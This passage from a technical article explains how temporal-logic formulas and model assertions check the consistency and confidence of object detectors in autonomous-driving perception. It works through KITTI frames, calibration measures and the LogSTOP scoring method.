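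Balakrishnan and colleagues look in the other direction. In their rule, an object with a confidence above 0.8 that is well inside the image must have existed in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. If "margin1" is the distance in pixels from the box of track 1 to the nearer side of the image, an STL version is:

```
always[0.03 s, 0.21 s] (
    (detected1 and confidence1 > 0.8 and margin1 > 50) implies
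    once[0.03 s, 0.05 s] (detected1 and confidence1 > 0.7) )
```

The original also sets limits for the top and bottom of the image. The outer window starts at frame 1 because frame 0 has no previous frame and would fail automatically. Track 1, the car, satisfies the formula. No other detection in the table has a confidence above 0.8, so the rule applies to no others.

A backward-looking rule suits a monitor that runs while the car drives, but it cannot detect that an object has vanished for good, because it tests only objects that are present. It flags an object that comes back after a gap or appears suddenly in the middle of the picture. The condition on the margin prevents false alarms from objects that enter or leave at the edge.

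Balakrishnan's team tested the rule in a driving simulator, on scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They reported the monitor's computing times but not how often the rule failed, so the experiment does not show how many detector errors the rule finds.

### The class must settle

The requirement that Hekmatnejad and colleagues draw from the Tempe crash (a class within one second, then no change) has two readings. Under the strict one, an object may never change class once it has one. For track 2, this is:

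```
always ( (cyclist2 implies always (detected2 implies cyclist2))
     and (pedestrian2 implies always (detected2 implies pedestrian2))
     and (car2 implies always (detected2 implies car2)) )
```

Track 2 violates it.

| Frame | Class | Left | Right | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 479 | 690 | 211 |
| 1 | cyclist | 493 | 699 | 206 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 511 | 724 | 213 |
| 3 | cyclist | 493 | 705 | 212 |
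| 4 | pedestrian | 551 | 658 | 107 |
| 5 | cyclist | 506 | 695 | 189 |

Between frames 1 and 2, the detector wrongly changes the cyclist's class to pedestrian. The left side of the box shifts by only 18 pixels and the right side by 25, and the old box covers 87 per cent of the new one. The width also fits the cyclist, since the pedestrian in the middle of the image never has a box wider than 117 pixels.

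The change in frame 4 has another cause. The tracker has given number 2 to the pedestrian, so the box shrinks to half its width. Track 4 fails for a similar reason, because its number belongs to a pedestrian in frame 0 and to a car in frame 3. The class formula alone cannot distinguish tracker errors from detector errors, so it helps to look at the boxes before blaming the detector.

Under the lenient reading, the class may change during the first second but not afterwards. Evaluated in the frame where track 2 is new, the formula is:

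```
eventually[0, 1 s] ( always (detected2 implies cyclist2)
                  or always (detected2 implies pedestrian2)
                  or always (detected2 implies car2) )
```

This is true for track 2, and would be for any sequence of classes in the table, because the recording lasts only 0.2 seconds and no change can follow its last frame. This version tests nothing unless the recording runs well beyond the time limit. In the Tempe data, the strict reading fails 5.2 seconds before impact, when "vehicle" changes to "other", and the lenient one fails a second later.

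The STPL formula takes the strict reading for objects that have a class and adds a part for objects that do not have one yet:

```
always for all A@x: (
    ( class(A) = none implies
        eventually ( τ − x ≤ 1 and F − x ≥ 1 and
            always exists B: (B = A and class(B) ≠ none) ) )
    and
    ( class(A) ≠ none implies
        always for all B: ( (F − x ≥ 1 and B = A) implies
            class(B) = class(A) ) ) )
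```

The part for unclassified objects is stricter than the English requirement. "Always exists B" requires the object to be present in every later frame, so a car that receives a class in time and then drives out of the picture violates the formula. Writing "for all B: (B = A implies class(B) ≠ none)" instead fixes this, but it also allows an object to vanish within the second without ever receiving a class. The six frames do not test this part because every detection in them has a class.

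A change of class can also be correct. A pedestrian who gets on a bicycle becomes a cyclist, so a rule for a city street may have to allow that transition.

### The box must move smoothly

Trackers often link detections by position, so a box that jumps can lead to a wrong link. The second rule of Balakrishnan and colleagues requires the previous box of an object to cover at least 30 per cent of its current box. Plain STL needs two extra signals to express this rule, which a script can compute beforehand. The signal "linked3" is true when track 3 exists in both the current and the previous frame, and "overlap3" is the share of the current box that the previous box covers.

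```
always (linked3 implies overlap3 ≥ 0.3)
```

Over all objects, with "for all" and "implies" in place of the faulty pairing in the printed formula, the rule becomes:

```
always for all A@x: previously for all B: ( B = A implies
    area(box(A) ∩ box(B)) ≥ 0.3 · area(box(A)) )
```

The next table gives the covered share as a percentage for each pair of consecutive frames. Objects 4 and 5 never appear in two consecutive frames.

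| Object | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 91 | 87 | 87 | 100 | 49 |
| 3 | 0 | 58 | 0 | – | – |

Object 3 fails twice, each time because its number moves to another person. Object 2 passes throughout, although its number moves from the cyclist to the pedestrian in frame 4 and back in frame 5. The pedestrian's small box lies entirely inside the cyclist's earlier one, so the covered share is 100 per cent.

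Intersection over union is more reliable. It is 43 and 49 per cent for those two wrong links, and at least 76 per cent for the correct links of object 2. But it is only 44 per cent for the correct link of the pedestrian at the right between frames 1 and 2, so no threshold on this measure separates all the correct links in these six frames from the wrong ones. Checking overlap catches big jumps, but catching a swap between two people who stand close together requires other evidence, such as the class or the width of the box.

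The result also depends on the frame rate. For the pedestrian at the right, the share never falls below 58 per cent between neighbouring frames, but it is 24 per cent between frames 0 and 3. At about eight frames a second, a camera would record frames 0 and 3 but not the two between them, and the requirement would be violated even though the pedestrian was detected correctly.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use this dependence to test the camera itself. They require a frame rate high enough that the box of each detected car overlaps its own first box by at least 10 per cent in the following three frames:

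```
always for all A@x: (
    (class(A) = car and previously for all C: C ≠ A) implies
    always ( 1 ≤ F − x ≤ 3 implies
        for all B: ( B = A implies
            area(box(A) ∩ box(B)) ≥ 0.1 · area(box(B)) ) ) )
```

Object 1 satisfies this easily, with a lowest value of 89 per cent. Object 4, which is a car in frame 3 only, also passes, because "for all B" ignores frames in which the object is missing. The condition "class(A) = car" follows the English sentence but does not appear in the published formula. Without it, the data in the table fail the requirement, because the boxes of object 3 in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap. The paper reports that the six frames satisfy the requirement, which is true only if it is limited to cars. The jump in object 3's position comes from the identity numbers, so its failure is not evidence of a slow camera.

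### Disappearing needs a reason

An object can leave a recording by crossing the edge of the image or by passing behind something. If a confidently detected object vanishes from the middle of the image with nothing in front of it, the detector has probably missed it. Hekmatnejad's team wrote a rule that a confidently detected object in the middle of the image may disappear only if another object close to it could have hidden it.

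A simple STL version for track 5 uses a signal "covered5", which is true when another detection overlaps the track's last known box.

```
always[0, 0.18 s] (
    (detected5 and confidence5 > 0.7 and margin5 > 50) implies
    always[0, 0.05 s] (detected5 or covered5) )
```

In frame 3, object 5 is a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.76. The STPL paper assumes an image width of 1,100 pixels for another requirement. If that width applies here, its box ends 102 pixels from the right edge. In frame 4, the object is gone and no other box is there, so the formula is false.

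Hekmatnejad and colleagues reach the opposite verdict on the six frames. They count all the objects as close to the borders, so the "if" part of their rule is never true and the rule is satisfied vacuously, meaning that it holds only because its condition never occurred. With a 50-pixel margin on each side, however, every box in the table counts as far from the edge. A wide margin can keep the rule from ever applying, without any warning, and a narrow one produces alarms for objects that really are leaving.

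The definition of "hidden" matters as much. If a neighbouring box in the last frame before the disappearance is enough to count as hiding an object, the pedestrian, object 5, passes, because car 4's box covers 86 per cent of the pedestrian's box in frame 3. But the pedestrian's box reaches 30 pixels further down the image than the car's. On a level road, this means the pedestrian is nearer to the camera, so the car cannot have hidden them. The STL version avoids the problem by checking for a covering box after the disappearance.

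This requirement also has a weakness, because any overlapping box satisfies it. For example, number 3 disappears after frame 3, but the requirement still passes because the same person appears in frame 4 as number 2. That is the right result, but the requirement would also pass if the detector lost a pedestrian beside a parked car, because the car's box could overlap the pedestrian's.

Even when the formula permits an object to disappear, it doesn't limit how long the object can stay hidden, so a pedestrian may remain behind a van indefinitely. The project slides in *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* raise the question of how long a system should keep tracking a hidden object.

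Related rules restrict how objects may appear or reappear. In one STPL requirement, an object that disappears at the right of the image may reappear only at the right during the next second. Another requires a car driving towards the camera car to have existed in the previous frame. Hekmatnejad's team applied it to two successive frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset that includes lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The camera shows a car in both frames, but in the earlier one the lidar has no points on it and the data do not list it. The formula is false in the later frame because the car appears at close range without being listed in the earlier one. Such a rule can reveal a missed object only after the detector has found it in a later frame.

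The occlusion rule also exposed the inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences (all but 0013, 0016, 0017 and 0018). It can check labels made by people because they have the same form as detections. In sequence 0008, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames, each with a car whose label did not fit the other occlusion labels. In one published example, a car is labelled "partly occluded" in frame 10 and "largely occluded" in frame 11.

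The count of 17 includes every sequence with at least one inconsistency, so it doesn't measure the share of labels that are wrong. The formula also doesn't identify which of two conflicting labels is wrong. It does give a person a short list of frames to check, which is useful for a dataset that others treat as ground truth.

### Model assertions

Engineers wrote similar checks as ordinary code before most of these formulas existed. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, started from a common fault in video analysis, where a detector finds a car in one frame, misses it in the next and then finds it again. A model assertion is a function that reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number for the severity of a suspected error, or 0 if it flags no error.

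For consistency checks, the programmer supplies only a way to identify an object, a list of attributes that must not change (such as the class) and a time T. The software then flags any object whose attributes change, or that is present or absent for less than T. The part about short absences is easy to write in STL. For track 3 and a T of 0.1 seconds, it is:

```
always ( (not detected3 and once[0.03 s, 0.05 s] detected3)
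    implies always[0, 0.1 s] not detected3 )
```

Track 3 disappears in frame 4 and reappears in frame 5, so it violates the formula. Track 5 disappears after frame 3 and does not return, so it satisfies the formula. A flicker check finds interrupted tracks but not lost ones, so it complements the persistence rule but cannot replace it.

Kang and colleagues drew 50 random cases flagged by each assertion and inspected them by hand.

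| Assertion | Lines of code, without shared helpers | Share of flagged cases with a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker (object briefly absent) | 18 | 96% |
| Appear (object briefly present) | 18 | 88% |
| Multibox (three vehicles overlap heavily) | 14 | 100% |
| Agree (camera and lidar boxes match) | 11 | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the step that identifies objects across frames had failed, as it did several times in the KITTI example. These figures show that the alarms were rarely false, but not what share of all detector errors the checks found. Measuring that share would require labels for the frames that raised no alarm.

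Some of the errors had high confidence scores, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes in the video, so a monitor that only flags low confidence would have missed them. A missing detection has no score, so flicker errors were given the average score of the surrounding boxes.

The flagged frames were also useful for training. The software replaces an inconsistent class with the object's most common class, and fills a gap with a box estimated from nearby frames. Kang's team retrained a detector on 1,000 frames from a street camera, 750 that had triggered the flicker check and 250 chosen at random. Its mean average precision on a different day of video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 per cent without any new human labels. The original detector had been trained on still photographs, and the team did not train another on ordinary frames from the same camera for comparison. Part of the gain may therefore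 come from training on the same scene rather than from the corrections.

In a separate experiment, Kang's team used the assertions to choose which frames people would label. This method reached a mean average precision of 62 per cent with 40 per cent fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by low confidence. The team did not use the flicker check on nuScenes because the labelled data had only two frames a second.

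They also wrote that some temporal checks might be better expressed in a dedicated language. After a first workshop paper in 2018, two groups had extended the idea by 2019. Temporal logics for perception developed alongside it, starting with TQTL in 2018 and followed by STQL and STPL. More recent work searches recordings for patterns. In *Timed Perception Pattern Matching using Spatial Timed Automata*, Yu and Waga add clocks to an approach that matches spatial patterns frame by frame, so a query can find times when a pedestrian was within 3 metres of the car for at least half a second. With a suitable pattern, the same kind of search could list every flicker in a large archive.

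Code is more flexible than a formula and can even correct an error. A formula has a fixed meaning that does not depend on one program, and it may come with a robustness value. A team can use both, with a script to compute signals such as "overlap3" and a formula to state the rule about them.

### Agreement between sensors

The rules so far compare one sensor's output with itself, but the outputs of two sensors can also be compared with each other. The camera–lidar assertion projects the three-dimensional boxes from the lidar onto the camera image and counts those that no camera box overlaps. A count above zero means that at least one of the two detectors is wrong, but doesn't show which. The sample code in the paper goes through the lidar boxes only, so it misses objects that the camera alone reports. A complete check also has to go through the camera boxes and count those that no lidar box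 overlaps.

Agreement in a single frame can be a coincidence, so a time window makes the check stronger. In 2024, Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, applied such a window to a simulated factory in which workers walk among fixed robots. Each worker wears a radio tag that gives a position every 0.02 seconds, and a camera-based detector gives another every 0.2 seconds. The two count as consistent if they stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for the last half second:

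```
agree = historically[0, 0.5 s] distance(radio, camera) ≤ 0.05 m
```

The robots work normally while the sensors agree. When the sensors disagree, the controller takes the worker's last consistent position and assumes that the worker has since been walking towards a robot at the highest plausible speed. If the worker could now be inside the virtual fence around that robot, the robot stops.

This is safe only if agreement implies accuracy, which the simulator can test because it knows where everyone really is. The requirement for each worker was:

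```
agree implies historically[0, 0.5 s] distance(true, measured) ≤ 0.8 m
```

They computed the robustness of this requirement on 1,000 simulated runs and applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn a model's errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. For 95 per cent, the method sorts the 1,000 results from best to worst and takes the 951st as the bound, which was a robustness of 0.098. Since this is positive, a new run from the same simulator satisfies the requirement with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

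Agreement between the two sensors to within 5 centimetres guarantees only that the position is right to within 80 centimetres, because both can be off in the same direction. The requirement also holds whenever the sensors disagree, and the study does not report how often they agreed. Disagreement may be common when people are moving. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 20 centimetres between two camera frames, so an old camera position can differ from a new radio position even if both were exact.

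### A detector that makes the same mistake in every frame

The main objection to consistency requirements is that a detector can meet them and still be wrong. If the detector had called the car with number 1 a cyclist in all six frames, the track would still persist, keep its class, move smoothly and never disappear. A detector would also pass if it reported a person on an advertising poster as a pedestrian in every frame, or if it never reported a child behind a pushchair.

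The objection is correct, and it matters most when engineers use the rules to improve the system. The easiest way to satisfy a rule against class changes is to smooth the classes, for example by giving each track its most common one. Track 2 is labeled a cyclist in four of its six frames, so smoothing would change the other two labels to cyclist. This would correct an error in frame 2 but create one in frame 4, where the number 2 belongs to the pedestrian, whom the detector had classified correctly with a confidence of 0.80. The track would then pass the class rule, and the output would not show that a correct class had been lost.

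Other checks catch some steady errors. Kang and colleagues include rules about single frames, such as the one against three heavily overlapping vehicles, which flag a mistake even if it recurs in every frame. They also suggest altering the input in ways that should not change the detection, such as painting a car another colour. A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Lidar would show that the person on the poster is flat, but fog can blind both lidar and a camera. The factory simulation did not include a shared cause of failure, because its radio error was random noise around the true position, independent of anything that might confuse the camera.

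Labelling data is still the most direct way to find steady errors, and it takes relatively few labels. A mistake that recurs in every frame of a track appears in any frame that a person labels, and ordinary frame-by-frame scores count it fully. A person would have to label nearly every frame to find a flicker that affects one frame in a hundred, whereas a consistency rule finds it without any labels.

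## Writing requirements on detection confidence

A track can keep its class and move smoothly while its confidence drops sharply. Confidence requirements limit how low the score may go, how fast it may fall, or how long it may take to reach a given level. Writing these short formulas is easier than interpreting a threshold such as 0.7 for a particular detector, or grading a noisy track when one low score can decide the result.

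### Four patterns

For a single track, the four common patterns are:

```
floor:           always confidence > 0.6
two thresholds:  always ( confidence > 0.7 implies
                          always[0, 0.21 s] confidence > 0.6 )
relative fall:   always confidence ≥ 0.9 · peak
time limit:      eventually[0, 0.21 s] confidence > 0.9
```

At 25 frames a second, a window of 0.21 seconds covers the current frame and the next five. The signal "peak" is the track's highest confidence in the last two seconds, and a script has to compute it beforehand. Tracks 1 and 2 of the KITTI recording have a detection in every frame, so there are no gaps to fill. The table gives the robustness of each formula on these two tracks.

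| Requirement | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Two thresholds | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Relative fall | 0.082 | −0.105 |
| Time limit | 0.02 | −0.10 |

A detector's confidence in a distant pedestrian may start at 0.4 and rise as the car approaches, so the track violates a confidence floor of 0.6 from its first frame. A floor therefore needs a condition, such as a minimum bounding-box height, that limits it to objects close enough to detect well.

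The two-threshold rule applies only once the score has exceeded 0.7. For the next five frames, the score must not fall below 0.6. The gap between the two thresholds allows small fluctuations that would violate a single-threshold rule. Car 4, with a confidence of 0.58 in frame 3, fails the floor but passes the two-threshold rule because its score never reaches 0.7.

The standard example for TQTL is the rule that if a cyclist label has a probability above 70 per cent, that probability must not fall below 60 per cent in the next five frames. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles using Quality Temporal Logic* (2019), Skysong Innovations' licensing page for the university's invention, gives the rule in this form. The project poster, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, also requires the object to remain a cyclist. It reports that a KITTI recording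 broke the rule because frames 84 and 85 contained no cyclist, so there was no cyclist score to compare with 0.6.

A limit on how far a score may fall relative to its earlier value does not need an absolute threshold, so it also covers objects with low scores. Under a 90 per cent limit, a track whose score has reached 0.50 must stay at or above 0.45. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the same limit in a requirement that they then relaxed because it was too strict. If the rule compares only neighbouring frames, a score can lose 5 per cent in every frame and still pass, although it has lost about 40 per cent after ten frames. The rule also rejects a track whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, even though 0.85 may still be high enough for the software that uses it.

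For the time limit, Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the example that some car in the current frame must reach a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds. Track 1 starts at 0.88 and reaches 0.92 after 0.12 seconds. In STPL, the requirement is:

```
x. exists A: ( class(A) = car and
    eventually ( τ − x ≤ 1.5 and confidence(A) > 0.9 ) )
```

The published formula has "exists A@x" instead, which fixes the confidence at its first value, 0.88, so the formula would never become true for this car. With the time stored separately, as above, the formula uses the current score.

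One spike is enough to satisfy "eventually". A stricter version requires three frames in a row above the level:

```
eventually[0, 0.13 s] always[0, 0.09 s] confidence1 > 0.9
```

Track 1 satisfies this with a robustness of 0.01, thanks to frames 3 to 5.

### The two-threshold rule by hand

Track 2 has the confidences 0.75, 0.57, 0.65, 0.59, 0.80 and 0.62. In each frame, the value of "implies" is the larger of two numbers. The first, 0.7 minus the confidence, is positive when the rule does not apply. The second is the smallest value of the confidence minus 0.6 over the current frame and the next five, or over as many of those frames as the recording contains.

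| Frame | Confidence | 0.7 minus confidence | Smallest margin above 0.6 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The outer "always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the robustness is −0.03, the value at frame 0. Frame 0 triggers the rule, and the score of 0.57 one frame later is 0.03 below the lower threshold. Raising the scores in frames 1 and 3 to just above 0.6 would make the track satisfy the rule. Lowering the score in frame 0 to 0.7 would also work, but that requires a change of 0.05, and the robustness reflects the smaller change.

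The detector is responsible for this failure, because frames 0 and 1 show the same cyclist in nearly the same place. In frame 4, however, the score of 0.80 belongs to the pedestrian, so the rule compares it with a cyclist's score in frame 5 and passes by luck.

On track 1, the lowest confidence in any frame is 0.88. The robustness is the smallest margin above the 0.6 threshold, which is 0.88 − 0.6 = 0.28.

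Adding the class to the rule, as the poster does, changes the result for track 2 to −0.05. The track is classified as a pedestrian in frame 2, and a wrong class counts as minus infinity, so no change to the later scores can make the track satisfy the rule. The only way to satisfy it is to lower the score in frame 0 by 0.05, so that the rule no longer applies.

The KITTI table has one score per detection, for the reported class. The 0.65 in frame 2 is therefore a score for "pedestrian", and the cyclist score in that frame is unknown. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that STPL could store a score for every class, but a rule such as "at least one class has a score above 0.8" would need quantifiers over classes as well as objects.

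### A pedestrian rule that never applies

Requirement 12 in the STPL paper, the pedestrian rule with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7 and a ban on overlapping boxes, has this formula:

```
always for all A@x: (
    (class(A) = pedestrian and confidence(A) > 0.8) implies
    always ( τ − x ≤ 1 implies
        exists B: ( B = A and class(B) = pedestrian
            and confidence(B) > 0.7
            and for all C: ( C ≠ B implies
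                not (box(B) overlaps box(C)) ) ) ) )
```

No pedestrian in the six frames scores above 0.8, so the formula is only vacuously true. The pedestrian in frame 4 scores exactly 0.80, which makes the robustness 0, on the boundary between passing and failing.

At 0.81 the requirement would have failed on every count in frame 5. The number has passed to a cyclist, the pedestrian's own score has dropped to 0.68, and the boxes of the two overlap. A second formula can expose a pass of this kind by checking whether the condition ever occurs:

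```
eventually exists A: (class(A) = pedestrian and confidence(A) > 0.8)
```

This is false on the six frames, so the pass is not evidence of a good detector.

The requirement's ban on overlaps is a weakness, because a pedestrian walking past a parked car would violate it even with a perfect detector. The absence of overlap would work better as a condition, so that the limit on confidence applies only while no other box covers part of the pedestrian.

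### What a score of 0.8 means

Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe the score as the probability that the object is correctly classified. That holds only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in unfamiliar conditions, defines a detector as calibrated if about 80 per cent of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), neural detectors are miscalibrated even on data similar to their training data.

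The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that is correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for classifiers. For detectors, the share that is correct becomes the precision:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |precisionₘ − confidenceₘ|

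Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a detector outputs 60 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 26 are correct. The gaps between average confidence and the fraction correct are 0.1 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.08. Requiring more overlap for a detection to count as correct changes the calibration of the same scores.

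Because the ECE is an average, it can hide errors that affect a formula's result. The 2025 review notes that many detections have scores close to zero. If 900 detections have an average confidence of 0.02 and 1 per cent of them are correct, while 100 have an average of 0.9 and 70 per cent are correct, the ECE is only 0.029. But a formula with a confidence threshold of 0.7 uses only the second group, where average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2. Calibration is more useful when measured on the detections that the vehicle's software receives.

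Calibration can also vary across the image. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a version of ECE by Küppers and colleagues that groups detections by box position and size as well as by confidence. For a car's detector, this could show that a score of 0.8 is accurate for nearby pedestrians but too high for distant ones.

Missed objects have no score and don't enter the ECE, so a perfectly calibrated detector could miss half the pedestrians. Detectors also don't output the probability that a stretch of road is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used confidence scores as a stand-in for that probability with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. For test regions of one size, the ECE was 0.99, almost the worst possible value. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant,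 reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, reduced it to 0.002. But when the regions were a different size from those used to fit the correction, the error returned to about its original level. This is another reason to be cautious about filling gaps in a track with a confidence of 0.

### Calibration in bad weather

A correction fitted in clear weather may not work in fog. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the ECE of several driving detectors and found that confidence became less reliable as conditions differed more from the training data, especially in low visibility. Lightweight detectors that find and classify objects in one step were the most stable, and DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest error.

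*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same weakness in post-training corrections for 3D object detectors, and proposes a correction that adapts to how unfamiliar the input is. An alternative is to recalibrate for the new conditions, but the standard methods need labelled examples from them.

Better calibration doesn't restore lost detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. In another test it reviews, a detector's thresholds were tuned on familiar data, and most of its errors on unfamiliar data were missed objects.

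The effect on a requirement depends on how the scores change. If fog lowers all scores, more tracks fail a rule that sets a minimum score of 0.6. But the two-threshold rule applies less often because fewer objects score above 0.7, so its pass rate can rise while the detector gets worse. If wrong detections keep high scores instead, they pass both rules.

### Where the detector cuts the signal

The confidence signal in a trace is what remains after two filters. A detector's network typically proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it by more than a set amount. The reporting threshold then removes boxes with low scores. (Some detectors apply the filters in the opposite order.)

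Non-maximum suppression can delete a detection after only a small change in how boxes overlap. If two people walk close together with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, their boxes may overlap just enough in one frame for the filter to delete the lower-scoring one. That person's signal then disappears, although the network still gives the box a score of 0.78. The remaining box can also come from a different proposal in each frame, which makes both the score and the position jump.

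The reporting threshold limits which requirements make sense. If the detector discards everything below 0.5, the formula "detected implies confidence > 0.4" can never fail. The stricter formula "detected and confidence > 0.4" only tests whether the detector reports the object, so it fails for an object with a score of 0.45, even though that score is above 0.4. The threshold in a formula should therefore be higher than the reporting threshold. When recording the detector's output for testing, it helps to use a lower reporting threshold than the vehicle does.

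None of the 20 detections in the KITTI table scores below 0.57, which suggests that a filter removed weaker ones. The cyclist in the middle of the image is detected in frames 3 and 5 but not in frame 4, where only the overlapping pedestrian remains. The cyclist's score may have fallen too low, or suppression may have deleted the box. These causes would need different repairs, and an engineer could tell them apart with the raw proposals.

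### After retraining

Average precision uses scores only to rank detections, so two models can have the same average precision and very different scores. Suppose a retrained model outputs the same boxes with every score squared. The ranking stays the same, but the scores of track 2 become 0.56, 0.32, 0.42, 0.35, 0.64 and 0.38. None exceeds 0.7, so the two-threshold rule now holds vacuously, and its robustness rises from −0.03 to 0.06 even though the detector has not improved.

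Even within one model, the same score can mean different things for different classes. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which car detections were correct half the time at a score of 0.5, while pedestrian detections were also correct half the time at a score of only 0.15. A specification can avoid both problems by stating the intended reliability, such as "the score at which 70 per cent of pedestrian detections are correct". The team then uses held-out labelled data to find that score for each class, and repeats this after every retraining.

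### One dip decides the robustness

Even with good thresholds, a noisy track is hard to grade because the robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst frame. Khare and colleagues compare the score sequences (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for "always car". With a threshold of 0.5, both have a robustness of −0.4, although the first probably shows a car with one missed detection and the second probably shows no car.

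A track that fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and stayed there for all five remaining frames would have the same robustness as track 2, −0.03, under both the floor and the two-threshold rule. An engineer with a thousand failed tracks to inspect therefore can't use robustness to separate brief dips from lasting ones.

"And" has the same weakness within a single frame. The robustness of "car and pedestrian" is the same when the car scores 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.6 as when both score 0.6.

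### LogSTOP

LogSTOP, by Khare and colleagues, replaces the minimum with a sum of logarithms, so every frame affects the result. It uses Linear Temporal Logic, which has "always" and "until" but no time windows. The smallest formulas are properties such as "car", each with a score from 0 to 1 in every frame.

The method first smooths the scores by replacing each one with the average of its neighbourhood, for example the frames immediately before and after it. The size of the neighbourhood can differ for each class. LogSTOP then applies these rules, where p is a smoothed score and a and b are the exponentials of the scores of A and B:

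```
score(property)     = log p
score(not property) = log(1 − p)
score(A and B)      = score(A) + score(B)
score(A or B)       = log(a + b − a · b)
score(always A)     = sum of score(A) over the remaining frames
score(A until B)    = score( B or (A and next (A until B)) )
```

"Next" refers to the following frame, and in the last frame "A until B" has the score of B. "And" and "or" follow the rules for probabilities of independent events. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so Khare and colleagues present the result as a practical score for comparing sequences, not as a probability.

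Without smoothing, "always car" scores −2.51 on the sequence 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and −6.91 on 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, so the two no longer tie. But every extra frame adds a negative number, so long sequences score lower than short ones, and a fixed threshold would reject them for their length. LogSTOP instead compares each sequence with a reference sequence of the same length, in which each property has a constant score, and accepts the sequence if it scores higher. The constant is normally the score at which half the detections are correct.

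With a constant of 0.5, the reference for three frames is −2.08, and the first sequence scores below it. Smoothing over neighbouring frames changes the sequence to 0.9, 0.63, 0.5 and raises its score to −1.26, which is high enough to match. A fixed threshold of log 0.5, or −0.69, would still reject it.

For "always" with a single property, the test is equivalent to checking whether the geometric mean of the scores exceeds the constant. With a constant of 0.6 and no smoothing, track 2 passes because its geometric mean is 0.66. The track that stays at 0.57 after the first frame fails because its geometric mean is just under 0.60.

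The paper's main example is "car until pedestrian" over four frames. The car scores are 0.9, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, and the pedestrian scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95. The low car score in the second frame looks like a missed detection. Smoothing raises the sequence's score from −1.54 to −1.25. The reference score is −1.38 with constants of 0.5 for cars and 0.15 for pedestrians, so the sequence matches only after smoothing.

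### Tests of LogSTOP

Khare and colleagues tested two tasks. In the matching task, a program decided whether a driving video of 10 to 50 frames satisfied a formula. The 7,468 cases covered 15 types of formula, and human labels supplied the right answers. The table reports balanced accuracy for this task, which is the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching cases. Guessing gives 0.50. In the search task, a program ranked 746 videos for each of 42 queries, and the table gives the share of queries for which the top result was relevant. The robustness method used the same smoothing and class thresholds as LogSTOP.

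| Detector | Matching, robustness | Matching, LogSTOP | Search, robustness | Search, LogSTOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| OWLv2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

LogSTOP's lead in matching is small. Both methods did much better than LongVA-7B (0.63), a small model that answers questions about video, and NSVS-TL (0.58), an earlier method based on temporal logic.

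The search task had only 42 queries, so its seemingly larger differences amount to eight more correct top results for YOLOv8, five for OWLv2 and two for Grounding DINO. Mean average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was 0.64 and 0.62 for the two methods with OWLv2 and the same for both with the other two detectors. In a second search test, on human actions, the two methods had the same share of correct top results, but the first relevant video appeared at rank 8.3 on average with LogSTOP and 11.7 with robustness.

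Khare and colleagues also removed one component at a time. In the matching task, using a fixed threshold instead of the reference sequence lowered performance by 9 to 11 percentage points, while going back from a sum to minimum-based robustness lowered it by 0.1 to 4. Removing the smoothing lowered it by less than one point, even though most detector errors lasted only one or two frames. Calibration added 5 points for OWLv2 and nearly 2 for Grounding DINO, but nothing for YOLOv8. In the search task, calibration mostly made the ranking worse.

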